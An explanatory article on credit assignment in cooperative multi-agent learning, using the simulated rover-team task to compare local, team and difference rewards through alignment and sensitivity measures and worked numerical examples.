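# Credit assignment and misaligned incentives in cooperative multi-agent learning, with simulated rover teams as the example

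## Learning agents, shared goals and the rover simulation

Cooperative multi-agent learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to do a job together. An agent is any program or robot that picks its own actions. The designer steers the learning with rewards, which are numbers that score what happened. If the whole team gets one score, it is hard to work out how much each agent contributed, which is called the credit assignment problem. If each agent gets its own score, learning is quicker, but the agents' incentives may be misaligned with the team's goal, so that every agent scores well while the team fails. Researchers have studied both problems for more than twenty years using a small simulated task in which a team of rovers drives around a flat plane and observes places of interest.

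### A single learner

At each time step, a single rover gets an observation of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the rover studies the policy is a neural network, and the rover learns by changing the network's weights. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the episode's end. Most methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that comes t steps later by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026) uses γ = 0.99 and rover episodes of 50 steps, so a reward at the end of an episode is multiplied by about 0.6 in the return calculated from the start.

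Many methods also learn to predict the return. The Q-function, written Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A critic is a learned estimate of this function or a similar one, usually a second neural network. The policy, called the actor in this arrangement, controls the rover, and the training procedure uses the critic to evaluate the actor's actions.

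Policy-gradient learning changes the weights a little at a time. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the basic update as the average of Q(s, a) ∇log π(a|s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from action a in state s and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks that action. The gradient ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in weight space that makes the action more probable, and Q(s, a) sets how far to move in that direction. Actions with high expected returns therefore become more frequent. The method needs some variation in reward, because if everything the agent has tried so far earned zero, the update is zero.

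Evolutionary search does not use gradients. It keeps a population of policies, runs them, scores each by its total reward for the episode, and replaces the worst with altered copies of the better ones. In the rover experiments in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-rover Systems* (Agogino and Tumer, 2004), each rover had its own population of ten networks. At the start of a trial, the rover chose the best of the ten with probability 0.9 and a random one otherwise, added random noise to its weights, and used the altered network for the whole trial. That network then joined the population with its score, and the worst member was removed. This procedure needs only one number per episode, so it suits rewards that come late. However, it learns nothing from the individual steps, and *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues,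 2020) identifies the large amount of experience it needs as its known weakness. The 2020 method evolves whole teams, while the 2004 experiments evolved each rover separately.

### Several learners and one team reward

A world with several agents still has a single state, which for rovers means the positions of everything on the plane, but no agent sees all of it. In the formal setting that Aydeniz and colleagues use, each agent receives a private, possibly noisy observation and picks one action, and the actions together move the world to its next state. Agents can receive two kinds of reward. A local reward goes to one agent at each step and depends on the state and that agent's own action. The team reward, G, is a single number for what the whole team achieved, and in their version it arrives only at the end of the episode. A designer can leave out local rewards and give every agent G.

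A designer who adds local rewards to a team task may unintentionally give agents a reason to act against the team's interest. Du and colleagues call a setting "cooperative" only if all agents share one reward, and "mixed-motive" if agents have individual rewards that partly agree and partly conflict. Their example is a football team whose players get a bonus for each goal they score. Every player still wants to win, but a player near the goal may now shoot when a pass would be better for the team.

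The simplest way to train a team is to treat its members as independent learners. Each runs a single-agent algorithm on its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment, which therefore changes as they learn. Suppose rover A learns to drive north because there is a valuable site there and rover B mostly wanders in the south. B then discovers the same site and starts getting there first. A loses the reward because B's policy has changed, even though the terrain and A's own behaviour are the same as before. This problem is called non-stationarity, and it undermines methods such as Q-learning, whose guarantees assume that the same action in the same state always has the same probabilities of each outcome and reward. A learner also has difficulty distinguishing a teammate's random exploration from chance in the environment, as Du and colleagues note.

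At the other extreme, a single controller could choose every agent's actions. It would have no teammates to adapt to, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size. Ten rovers with five possible moves each have nearly ten million joint actions at every step. The controller must also collect all the rovers' observations during the mission.

The usual compromise is centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, the critic takes in the observations and actions of all agents, while each policy takes in only its own agent's observations. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and each agent acts on what it can sense. This approach requires a training environment where all of this information is available at once, which in practice means a simulator. That is a reasonable assumption for rovers. In the NASA preprint of their 2004 paper, *Efficient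 Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*, Agogino and Tumer expect that rovers will typically learn in a simulator and later apply what they learned where they are deployed. However, a central critic that estimates only the team's future reward does not determine how much each agent contributes to it.

### Two kinds of credit assignment

In *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, also from 2004, Agogino and Tumer distinguish two problems that arise together when a team receives a late reward. Structural credit assignment means working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result, such as one player's part in a robot football team's win. Temporal credit assignment means working out which earlier action led to a later reward. Their example is a player who wins at checkers but cannot tell which of the many moves won the game or which were mistakes.

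Rovers face both structural and temporal credit assignment problems. The structural problem arises when, for example, ten rovers finish an episode with a high team reward because one of them drove to the most valuable site. All ten receive the same reward, including one that never moved. Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer (2014) note in *Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration* that in a team of 100 agents whose contributions are equal and additive, each agent is responsible for 1 per cent of the reward it receives. The reward may rise while an agent does nothing, because others happened to do well, and the agent may then learn to keep doing nothing. The temporal problem arises even for a single rover. Suppose a rover turns left at step 5 to get round an obstacle, reaches a site at step 40, and receives its reward at step 50. The turn enabled the rover to earn the reward, but it happened 45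 steps earlier, and the last ten of those steps had no effect on the outcome.

Agogino and Tumer show that the two problems have the same form. A single agent that moves from state to state can be treated as a team of learners, one at each state, each deciding only where to send the agent next. The rewards along the agent's path then add up to a team reward, so working out which move mattered is the same as working out which learner mattered. Two standard methods correspond to two ways of rewarding team members. Monte Carlo estimation credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, while Q-learning credits it in full only with the immediate reward and uses its own estimates for the rest. The paper works this out for simple deterministic problems, with an agent on a grid and no rovers. Because of the equivalence, a known weakness of a method for one problem is worth looking for in its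 counterpart for the other, though neither problem becomes easier. A rover team whose reward comes at the end of the episode faces both problems together.

### The rover simulation

The task came out of work at NASA's Ames Research Center and was chosen for practical reasons. Yliniemi and colleagues describe an imaginary operator who steers a Mars rover by joystick, sees the ground change ahead and orders a turn, but does so six minutes too late. Moving a short way and then waiting for instructions is safe but very slow, so the rover has to make its own decisions. Once it does, several cheap rovers have advantages over one expensive machine, because the mission survives the loss of a rover and the team can be in several places at once.

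Such a team has no central controller. A controller would depend on communication links that distance, terrain and power make unreliable, its failure could stop every rover at once, and it would have to solve the problem for all of them together. Elaborate teamwork protocols are also fragile, because rovers break down and new ones that nobody planned for may join. Researchers are therefore interested in rovers that learn separately, under carefully chosen rewards.

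Agogino and Tumer used the simulation to test the difference reward, which pays an agent the team reward minus what it would have been without that agent. In their version each site i has a fixed position Lᵢ and a value Vᵢ. (Most papers say "point of interest", or POI, for a site.) Rovers observe a site better from close up, and only the closest rover's observation counts. The team reward for a trial is

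G = Σₜ Σᵢ Vᵢ / minⱼ δ(Lᵢ, Lⱼₜ)

where Lⱼₜ is the position of rover j at time step t, and δ is the squared distance with a floor of 25, the square of 5 units, so that a rover on top of a site does not send the score to infinity. (The printed definition takes the smaller of the squared distance and the floor. That must be a slip, given the purpose stated for it.) A site of value 100 with a rover 10 units away thus adds 1 to G in that step, and 4 once the rover is within 5 units. A second rover at 10 units adds nothing, so the team does best to spread out.

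Each rover has a coarse view of its surroundings, which it divides into four quadrants with two sensors for each. One sensor adds up the values of the sites in the quadrant, each divided by its squared distance from the rover. The other does the same for rovers, counting each as one. A site of value 4 at 20 units and a site of value 1 at 10 units both give a reading of 0.01, so the rover cannot tell them apart. The eight readings go into a small network with ten hidden units, and two outputs set the movement along two axes. Agogino and Tumer explain in their preprint that a network can fairly easily turn four regions into a two-dimensional movement, and that finer sectors would mean more inputs. In the first experiments, ten rovers started together near the middle of a plane of 100 by 115 units and had 15 time steps. A harder version had thirty rovers and thirty sites in new random places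 every episode, so memorising a route did not help.

Later researchers kept the plane and the sites but changed much else. Tumer and Agogino (2005), in *Coordinating Multi-Rover Systems*, moved to dynamic and noisy environments. The most consequential change is coupling, the number of rovers that must be at a site together for it to count as observed. Khadka and colleagues try couplings from 1 to 7. The team reward, given at the end of the episode, is the percentage of sites observed. The rovers do not know the coupling and have to infer it from the rewards, which is difficult because, at a coupling of three, the team earns the same reward for sending two rovers to a site as for sending none. Each rover also receives a local reward at every step, the negative of its distance to the nearest site. This teaches it to drive to sites, but not always to the right one. In a two-rover example in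 the same paper, the team needs one rover to pass up the nearer site. These rovers also have finer sensing, with separate readings for sites and for rovers in every 10 degrees of the circle, but a near object can hide a far one.

Researchers still use the simulation. Aydeniz and colleagues set couplings of 3 to 6. In their variant with one site, the team has exactly as many rovers as the site requires, so the reward, which is either 0 or 1, is 0 if any rover is absent. *Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems* (Santos, Aydeniz and colleagues, 2026) requires rovers to stay at a site for a set time and gives the team reward at every time step. It also scores the team on two objectives, so the search returns a set of policies with different trade-offs between them. In one task, two rovers start beside sites worth 1 point per step, while a wall hides another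 pair worth 5, and the team has to give up early reward to reach the hidden pair.

These versions differ so much in difficulty that we can infer little about one from results on another. In the 2004 version, almost any movement changes G slightly, so the agents always have something to learn from. With a coupling of 6, a single site and a reward at the end, an untrained team earns zero for nearly everything it does.

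### What "no communication" means

Papers on this simulation often state that the rovers do not communicate, meaning that no rover sends messages to another. The rovers may still sense one another. Santos and colleagues rule out communication but have each rover act on its distance to sites and to nearby rovers. A rover can therefore see that another rover is already at a site and go elsewhere, but it cannot ask where a teammate is heading or announce its own plan. Methods in which agents pass information to each other while acting form a separate family, which Du and colleagues review under the heading of communication.

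The restriction applies only during the mission. During training, a central critic may use every rover's observations, and a rover's reward may depend on what the other rovers did.

Yliniemi and colleagues plot performance against a "communications radius", but this is how far a rover can sense other rovers and sites. The range matters a great deal because two rovers on opposite sides of a site, each out of the other's range, will each act as if it were the only observer. Teams trained on the team reward did best when the rovers could sense far, but they did slightly better with a very short range than with a moderate one. Yliniemi and colleagues suggest that rovers that cannot sense their neighbours behave much as they would under a purely local reward, which in that experiment did less harm than a little knowledge of where the others were.

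## Checking whether a local reward serves the team goal

In the two-rover example from Khadka and colleagues, the team has two sites to observe, and each site needs only one rover. Rover 1 is closer to site 2 but has enough fuel to reach either site, while rover 2 can reach only site 2. The team observes both sites only if rover 1 makes the longer trip to site 1 and leaves site 2 to rover 2.

The numbers here are illustrative, since the paper gives none for this situation. Suppose that over a whole episode, rover 1 receives a local reward of 7 for going to site 2, a reward of 2 for going to site 1, and 0 for staying where it is. The team reward is 0.5 for each site observed.

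| Rover 1 | Rover 2 | Rover 1's local reward | Team reward (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| site 2 | site 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| site 1 | site 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| stays put | site 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| site 2 | stays put | 7 | 0.5 |
| site 1 | stays put | 2 | 0.5 |
| stays put | stays put | 0 | 0 |

Rover 1 gets the most local reward at site 2, whatever rover 2 does. If rover 1 learns from that reward alone, it will end up there, and the team will observe only one of the two sites. The best team result gives rover 1 five points less local reward (2 instead of 7) but raises G by 0.5.

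Site 1 is never the worse choice for the team. It gives 1.0 instead of 0.5 if rover 2 goes to site 2, and makes no difference if rover 2 stays put. Rover 1 can't ask what rover 2 is doing, but it doesn't need to know to choose well. Rover 2's behaviour still affects how easily rover 1 can learn that site 1 is better. If rover 2 reaches site 2 in a fraction p of episodes, site 1 is better for the team by 0.5p on average. Early in training p is close to zero, so this advantage is small and hard for rover 1 to detect.

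### What rover 1 gives up

The size of the five-point sacrifice depends on a scale that the designer made up. The designer added the local reward because G comes rarely and distance is easy to learn from. Multiplying the local reward by ten would make the sacrifice 50 points, but the rovers would still drive the same routes and observe the same sites. Rover 1 does use more fuel, but the local reward doesn't count fuel.

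The size of the loss also depends on when it is measured. The paper's local reward at each step is minus the distance to the nearest site, so a rover parked at either site gets zero. Both choices therefore end with the same reward, and the loss arises during the trip. For example, suppose that rover 1 starts at 0 on a line and rover 2 at 4, with site 1 at −4 and site 2 at 2. Rovers move one unit per step and an episode lasts four steps, so rover 1 can just reach site 1 and rover 2 cannot.

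| Rover 1's plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| go to site 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| go to site 1 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| stay put | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −8 |

Adding 8 to each total gives the 7, 2 and 0 in the earlier table. This doesn't change which plan is best, because every episode has the same length. A designer who looked only at the last column of steps would see no reason for rover 1 to prefer site 2.

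The first step towards site 1 brings a lower reward than standing still, because it takes the rover away from site 2 before site 1 becomes the nearest. The effect of this depends on the discount factor γ. Khadka and colleagues use γ = 0.5 for the learner that trains on local rewards in their larger rover experiments. With that value, the totals are −1 for site 2, −3.75 for staying put and −4.25 for site 1, so the trip the team needs becomes the worst of the three plans. With γ = 0.97, their setting for the methods they compare against, the order is the same as without discounting.

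A true conflict of interest is different from a badly designed reward. Suppose two space agencies own one rover each, and the owner of rover 1 needs data from site 2. Sending rover 1 to site 1 then deprives that agency of data it needs, and rewriting a reward function won't make up the loss. The agency may want compensation, or may exaggerate how badly it needs site 2. Economists study such cases in mechanism design, the theory of setting rules for people who already have goals. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, separate this from their own problem, in which the designer sets every agent's payoff from the start. They note that the Groves mechanism, a classic scheme, is meant to deal with people who misreport what they want, a difficulty that doesn't arise when the designer chooses the payoffs. They also remark that whether the sum of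 a payoff and an added incentive is called a "new payoff" or an "old payoff with an incentive" is only a choice of words. The formulas may therefore look the same in both cases, and telling the cases apart requires checking whether anybody outside the formula bears the loss.

Judging a result depends on whether the agents' individual scores matter or only the team total. In a small example from the same paper, two agents move along a row of six squares that holds one token worth 10 and another worth 5. If agent 2 takes the token worth 10, which is next to it, agent 1 arrives too late and the total is 10. If agent 2 turns the other way and takes the token worth 5, agent 1 reaches the larger one and the total is 15. Agents that each receive the value of their own tokens settle on the total of 10, because agent 2 would otherwise lose 5 points. That outcome is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no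 other set of moves would improve both agents' scores. If the agents were people with claims of their own, this might be a reason to accept the outcome, or at least to compensate agent 2 for taking the smaller token, but a designer who cares only about the total would consider the outcome bad.

### Alignment

The two-rover case is easy to see through, but with thirty rovers and a hundred sites nobody can inspect every choice. Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, therefore define two quantities that a designer can estimate by sampling. The one they call the degree of factoredness, here alignment, is the share of cases in which a change by one agent moves its own reward and the team reward in the same direction. For agent i with reward g, in state z, it is

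F(z) = Σ u[(g(z) − g(z′)) × (G(z) − G(z′))] / Σ 1

where both sums run over alternative states z′ that differ from z only in agent i's part, and u[x] is 1 if x is greater than 0 and 0 otherwise. If both rewards rise or both fall, the product is positive and the case counts as agreement.

For rover 1, we can treat each of its three plans as a state and compare them in pairs.

| Change of plan by rover 1 | Local reward | G if rover 2 goes to site 2 | G if rover 2 stays put |
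|---|---|---|---|
| from site 1 to site 2 | +5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| from staying put to site 1 | +2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| from staying put to site 2 | +7 | 0 | +0.5 |

If rover 2 goes to site 2, the rewards agree on one pair, disagree on another and tie on the third, which gives an alignment of 1/3. If rover 2 stays put, they agree on two pairs and tie on one, which gives 2/3.

These figures follow the published formula, which counts a tie as a failure. If rover 2 goes to site 2, rover 1's choice between staying put and going to site 2 leaves G unchanged, so even G compared with itself scores only 2/3, although Agogino and Tumer give it a degree of 1. Ties are common in practice. Many of the 30 rovers in their simulation can move without changing G, because only the closest rover to each site affects it. When G is a count of observed sites, most small movements also leave it unchanged. Counting ties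 as agreement would give rover 1's local reward 2/3 and 1 in the two cases. Leaving out the pairs on which G ties would give 1/2 and 1. The last rule seems the most useful, because it keeps only the choices that affect G and gives G itself a full score, but any figure ought to be reported with the number of ties.

*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a method for teams whose members act in a fixed order, uses an all-or-nothing definition. An agent's reward is factored if it ranks the agent's actions exactly as the team reward does, including ties, for every fixed choice by the others. With rover 2 at site 2, rover 1's local reward fails this test in two ways. It ranks site 2 above site 1, which is the wrong order, and it ranks site 2 above staying put, although the team reward is the same for both. Only the first mismatch does harm. The preference for driving over standing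 still is the useful part of the local reward, because it teaches the rover to navigate.

Some training methods assume that local rewards serve the team goal. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) uses a teacher's preferences about each agent's behaviour, and assumes that improving any agent's local reward never lowers the team's return. A local reward of minus the distance to the nearest site breaks this assumption, since moving rover 1 from site 1 to site 2 adds five points to its reward and halves G. The paper also assumes that harm to other agents doesn't outweigh the gain to the agent that improves. The token example breaks this second assumption, since agent 2 gains 5 by taking the larger token and agent 1 loses 10. Neither case refutes the method, because its local rewards represent each agent's contribution to the whole task and may depend on what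 every agent does. A teacher who knew how far rover 2 could drive would prefer site 1 for rover 1, but the method leaves the teacher to work out these contributions.

The comparison needs to be with the team reward. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) defines a measure that it also calls incentive alignment, the average correlation between the agents' step-by-step shaping rewards (extra rewards that guide learning). A second measure, payoff imbalance, is 0 if all agents collect the same total and approaches 1 as a few of them collect most of it. For the rovers on the line, these measures give the better scores to the worse outcome. If both rovers drive to site 2, each starts two units away and receives −1, 0, 0, 0, so the correlation is 1 and the imbalance is 0, the best possible values. If rover 1 goes to site 1 instead, the correlation drops to 0.77 and the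 imbalance rises to 0.71, while the team observes twice as many sites. The measures may still be useful for finding rewards that set agents against each other, but they can't detect when agents agree on an outcome that is worse for the team.

### Sensitivity

Giving every rover G solves the alignment problem at once, since an agent's reward and the team reward are then the same number. The difficulty is that each rover has little influence on it. Agogino and Tumer measure this with learnability, here sensitivity. For a state z and an alternative z′, they compute

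L(z, z′) = |change in g if only agent i switches to its part of z′| / |change in g if all the others switch to theirs|

and average the ratio over many alternatives z′. A high value means that the reward depends mostly on the agent's own behaviour. A purely local reward doesn't change at all when the others do, so the denominator is zero and the sensitivity is infinite.

In the best outcome of the two-rover example, each rover goes to its own site. If either rover stays put instead, G falls by 0.5. The ratio of the two drops is 1, so with two rovers the team reward is still quite informative.

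If G is the sum of contributions from 30 rovers that vary independently and by equal amounts, each rover accounts for 1/30 of the variance of G, or about 3 per cent, because the variances of independent quantities add up. The rest is noise for that rover's learning. If influence is measured by standard deviation instead, one rover's influence is 1/√29, or about 19 per cent, of that of the other 29 combined. Both figures describe the same situation, so one has to check which of them an author is using.

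Suppose one rover in a team of 30 is trying to find out which of two plans adds 1 to the team reward and which adds 0. If each of the other 29 independently adds 0 or 1 with equal chance, their total has a standard deviation of about 2.7. The rover then has to try each plan about 58 times for the difference of 1 to stand out by two standard errors. In a team of ten, it would need 18 tries of each plan, and with a noiseless reward that depended only on its own plan, it would need one. The figure of 58 assumes that the teammates behave the same way on average throughout, which isn't true while they are learning too.

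Deshmukh and colleagues use "opacity" for the variance that teammates cause in an agent's reward. They find that for a shared reward this variance grows linearly with team size, as it does in this calculation. Tumer and Agogino (2002) compare the effect to stock options, which give every employee a reason to help the company but work better in a small company, because employees of a large one can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

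The figure of 3 per cent is for an idealised team. In the rover simulation where only the closest observation counts, the sensitivity of G depends on where the rovers are. A rover that is second-closest to every site has no influence on G, while a lone rover beside a valuable site may have a lot. The average of the ratios is also undefined if the teammates' switch leaves G unchanged in even one alternative, because the denominator of that ratio is zero. This happens even with two rovers. If both are at site 2 and rover 2 leaves, G remains at 0.5.

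### Purely local and purely shared rewards

Agogino and Tumer observe that a reward with high alignment generally has low sensitivity, and vice versa. In a stricter version from the earlier theory, Tumer and Agogino (2002) report that it is generally impossible for every agent's reward to be both fully aligned and independent of all the other agents. The two-rover case shows why. Whether site 2 is a good place for rover 1 depends on where rover 2 goes, and a reward that doesn't depend on rover 2 can't reflect that.

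Yliniemi and colleagues give the example of rewarding each rover for the number of photographs it takes of interesting rocks. This reward is highly sensitive, but hundreds of pictures of the same rock earn the same score as hundreds of pictures of different rocks. The harm such a reward does depends on the layout. In the main experiments of Tumer and Agogino (2002), 40 agents collected tokens on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, and each token could be taken only once. When the most valuable tokens were in one corner, agents rewarded for their own tokens all headed there and collected less than agents moving at random. The same reward did much better when a ridge of fairly valuable tokens ran along one side of the grid, because agents crowding towards the most valuable squares found plenty of tokens nearby. A designer who had tested the reward only on the second layout might have thought it safe.

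Agents that received the full team score learned slowly and did only slightly better than the selfish ones on the first layout. They coped in small teams, but their results deteriorated rapidly as the team grew, with the grid and episode length scaled up to keep the task equally hard. Tumer and Agogino (2006), in *Efficient Reward Functions for Adaptive Multi-rover Systems*, also found that the team reward fell further behind a better-designed one as the number of rovers and their sensor noise increased.

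Agents can learn slowly even when their reward matches the team goal. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* tests rewards on the bar problem, in which agents choose nights to visit a bar that is best when it isn't too crowded. Agents that received the team reward eventually reached the best possible result, but they took 1,250 simulated weeks when only one night counted and 6,500 weeks when all seven counted equally. A reward that divided the proceeds among the agents produced poor results that grew worse as the agents learned. When only one night counted, it was in every agent's interest to attend that night, and the crowd reduced the total they had to share. Because more training helps with the team reward but does harm with the divided one, a disappointing learning curve is a reason to check the reward's alignment before extending the run.

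Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove that learning from a shared team reward can be slow. In their worst case, each of n agents chooses between a right action, with a local reward of 1, and a wrong action, with a local reward of 0. The team reward is the share of agents that chose correctly. That share can take only n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different records, and the learner must use the record to find nearly all of the n right actions. A learner that sees only the team reward therefore needs at least (0.32n − 1.39) / log(n + 1) trials to get close to the best result. If every agent's local reward were visible, one trial would be enough in this example, because each agent would see whether its action had earned 1 or 0.

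The bound is roughly proportional to team size. Bagnell and Ng illustrate it with 100,000 traffic lights, which might need on the order of 100,000 days of experience, though their formula gives about 2,800 days, or nearly eight years. For 30 rovers, the formula gives between two and three trials, so it does not explain why rover teams have trouble with G. They have trouble in practice because of noise and teammates that keep changing, and real learning methods perform far worse than the theoretical limit.

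Bagnell and Ng's positive result is that the number of trials need only grow with the logarithm of n if local rewards are available, but the conditions are strict. The local rewards must add up to the global one, each agent may directly affect only a few neighbours, and the learner needs a way of exploring that covers every local situation. Most importantly, the learner must use the local rewards to estimate how the whole system works, then compute the policy with the best total. The result therefore doesn't cover agents that each maximise their own local reward. Bagnell and Ng tried that too, on a ring of computers that fail more often when a neighbour has failed. It learned much faster than training on the global reward, but they point out that it isn't guaranteed to reach the best cooperative solution. Rewarding each rover with minus its distance to the nearest site doesn't meet even the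 first condition, since these rewards don't add up to the number of sites observed.

### What the two tests can miss

Alignment and sensitivity are both calculated at particular states, which someone has to choose. Agogino and Tumer let rovers act at random, record the states they pass through, and estimate both quantities at each. They then plot the results on a grid, with nearness to sites on one axis and nearness to other rovers on the other, and average the values within each square. Agogino and Tumer (2008) report in *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* that, in their harder, changing environment, choosing a good reward this way was about a hundred times faster than running full simulations.

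The plots show variation that an average hides. Yliniemi and colleagues examine a local reward based only on each rover's own observations. Its alignment is low in the middle of the plot, where moderate numbers of rovers and sites are nearby, and rovers spend most of their time in these conditions. When alignment is plotted by position on the ground, the same reward conflicts with the team goal in the empty stretch that a rover must cross to reach a distant, valuable site. Rover 1's first step towards site 1 is a small example of this. The team reward is sensitive enough close to a site but very insensitive in most other places.

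Rovers that act at random may visit different states from rovers that have learned something. Agogino and Tumer acknowledge this, and add that a preliminary check in the rover simulation showed little difference. That is reassuring for their task, but I would not expect it to hold everywhere, because learning can lead agents to the states where a reward is misaligned. For example, when rover 2 goes to site 2, rover 1's local reward has an average alignment of 1/3 over its three plans. Training on that reward would take rover 1 to site 2 as well, where the alignment is zero because neither alternative changes the local and team rewards in the same direction.

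A reward's measured alignment depends just as much on what teammates do. Rover 1's alignment was 1/3 or 2/3 depending on rover 2's behavior. Early in training, rover 2 mostly fails to reach site 2, so a designer would measure a value close to 2/3. As rover 2 improved, the reward would appear to get worse even though its formula hadn't changed. The test is therefore worth repeating with trained teammates as well as untrained ones.

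Alignment also measures only whether the local reward and G change in the same direction, regardless of the size of the change. A reward that agrees with G on 99 trivial changes and disagrees on the one that decides the mission scores 99 per cent. The score depends on which actions are compared, too. Without the option of staying put, rover 1 has only one pair of actions to compare, and its alignment when rover 2 is at site 2 falls from 1/3 to zero.

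Finally, each test changes only the agent or only its teammates, so neither shows whether a team can get from a poor joint plan to a good one. Tumer and Agogino (2002) state that if every reward is fully aligned, the points at which no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour are local maxima of G, but not necessarily the highest. Suppose both rovers receive G, rover 1 is at site 2 and rover 2 stays put, which gives the team a score of 0.5. Rover 1 gains nothing by moving to site 1, and rover 2 gains nothing by driving to site 2, but if both moved, the score would double.

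## Paying each agent for the difference it makes

The difference reward, D, pays an agent the team reward minus what the team reward would have been without that agent. It is meant to keep the alignment of G while removing most of the noise that teammates add. For agent i,

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

where z is the state of the whole team, and z₋ᵢ is the same state with agent i taken out and everyone else left where they were. In the 2004 rover simulation, suppose one rover is 10 units from a site worth 100 and another is 20 units away. The site adds 100/100 = 1 to G. Without the nearer rover it would add 100/400 = 0.25, so the nearer rover earns 0.75. The farther rover earns 0, because G would be the same without it.

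The proof that D is aligned takes two lines. If only agent i changes its behaviour and the state goes from z to z′, then z₋ᵢ = z′₋ᵢ, and therefore

Dᵢ(z) − Dᵢ(z′) = [G(z) − G(z′)] − [G(z₋ᵢ) − G(z′₋ᵢ)] = G(z) − G(z′).

D and G change by exactly the same amount, which is more than alignment requires. The proof uses only the fact that agent i cannot affect the subtracted term. Subtracting any other quantity that agent i cannot affect would also work, so *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* treats D as one member of a family of aligned rewards. The choice of what to subtract affects only the sensitivity.

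An agent's own actions affect D exactly as much as they affect G, so any gain in sensitivity must come from reducing the effect of its teammates' actions. Subtracting G(z₋ᵢ) removes everything the teammates achieve on their own. In the earlier example of 30 rovers that each add 0 or 1 to the team reward, a rover needed about 58 tries of each plan to tell them apart. With D it needs one try of each, because the other 29 contributions cancel. They cancel completely only because the team reward in that example is a sum of separate contributions. A rover observing a site loses some D when a teammate approaches the same site, so its reward still depends partly on the others.

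### The two rovers again

In the two-rover example, the team earns 0.5 for each observed site, and rover 2 can reach only site 2.

| Rover 1 | Rover 2 | G | D for rover 1 | D for rover 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| site 2 | site 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| site 1 | site 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| stays put | site 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| site 2 | stays put | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| site 1 | stays put | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
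| stays put | stays put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When rover 2 is at site 2, rover 1 now receives 0 for going to site 2 and 0.5 for going to site 1. The local reward gave it 7 and 2 for the same choices. Site 1 is now the better choice for rover 1's own score, so it no longer has to give up five points to go there.

The first row shows a weakness. If both rovers are at site 2, both earn 0, although the team needed one of them there to observe it. Zero is a useful signal for rover 1, which can earn 0.5 elsewhere. But rover 2 has nowhere else to go, and while rover 1 is at site 2, rover 2 earns 0 whether it makes the trip or stays put. It therefore learns nothing about a trip that the team will need as soon as rover 1 leaves. Likewise, if ten rovers crowd around one site, each is redundant given the other nine, so all ten earn 0 and none has a reason to stay. If they all leave at once, no rover observes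 the site. D correctly scores the departure of any one rover, but it doesn't measure the effect of several leaving together.

A second weakness of D is that the rovers can still get stuck, as they did under G. While rover 2 stays put, rover 1 earns 0.5 at either site, so it may settle at site 2. D cannot remove such traps, because when one agent changes its action, its D changes by the same amount as G.

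This example is also too small for D to reduce the noise much. On average, site 1 is better for rover 1 by the same amount under either reward. Rover 2's behaviour affects only the reward for site 1 under G and only the reward for site 2 under D, so comparing the two sites is no easier under D. D can even vary when G does not. If both rovers are at site 2 and rover 2 leaves, G stays at 0.5 but rover 1's D rises from 0 to 0.5. D helps most when a team has many members whose work has little to do with the agent's own.

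### Wolpert and Tumer's collectives

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer introduced the difference reward in 1999 in their work on collectives, groups of self-interested learners with a score for the whole group. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* they call it the "wonderful life utility" because it compares the world with one in which the agent "had never existed". The name refers to the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which an angel shows a man what his town would have been like without him. Tumer and Agogino note that the difference reward is similar to Vickrey tolls in economics, which also make people account for their effects on others.

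D also changes the outcome of the two-token example. If agent 2 takes the token worth 10, it receives 10 at the first step and −10 at the second, for a total of 0, because agent 1 would otherwise have picked up that token by then. If it turns the other way, it earns 5 for a token that nobody else would have reached. Agent 2 now prefers the token worth 5, and the team collects 15 points instead of 10.

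To compute the subtracted term, a designer can remove the agent, replace its action with a fixed one, or replace its action with a fictitious average made up of one-third of each of three possible actions. Tumer and Agogino tested removal and the average action on the grid where agents rewarded for their own tokens had done worse than random. With 40 agents, removal worked very well, and the average action gave almost the best possible result. The average action was clearly better with 100 agents. Results with either method changed little as the team grew from 10 to 100.

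A third version, the "aristocrat utility", subtracts the average team reward over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each. In theory this gives nearly the highest sensitivity that an aligned reward can have. But the weights come from the agent's own policy, so when the agent learns from the new reward, its policy changes, and so does the reward it should receive. Tumer and Agogino avoid this problem by treating all actions as equally likely.

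### Calculating D with partial information

To calculate D for a rover, one needs to know, for every site, how close the nearest other rover is. A simulator has this information, but a rover that calculates its own reward during a mission may not. In their paper linking structural and temporal credit assignment, Agogino and Tumer define two substitutes. If z° is the part of the state that agent i knows about, then

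truncated D = G(z°) − G(z°₋ᵢ)

estimated D = E[G(z) | z°] − E[G(z₋ᵢ) | z°]

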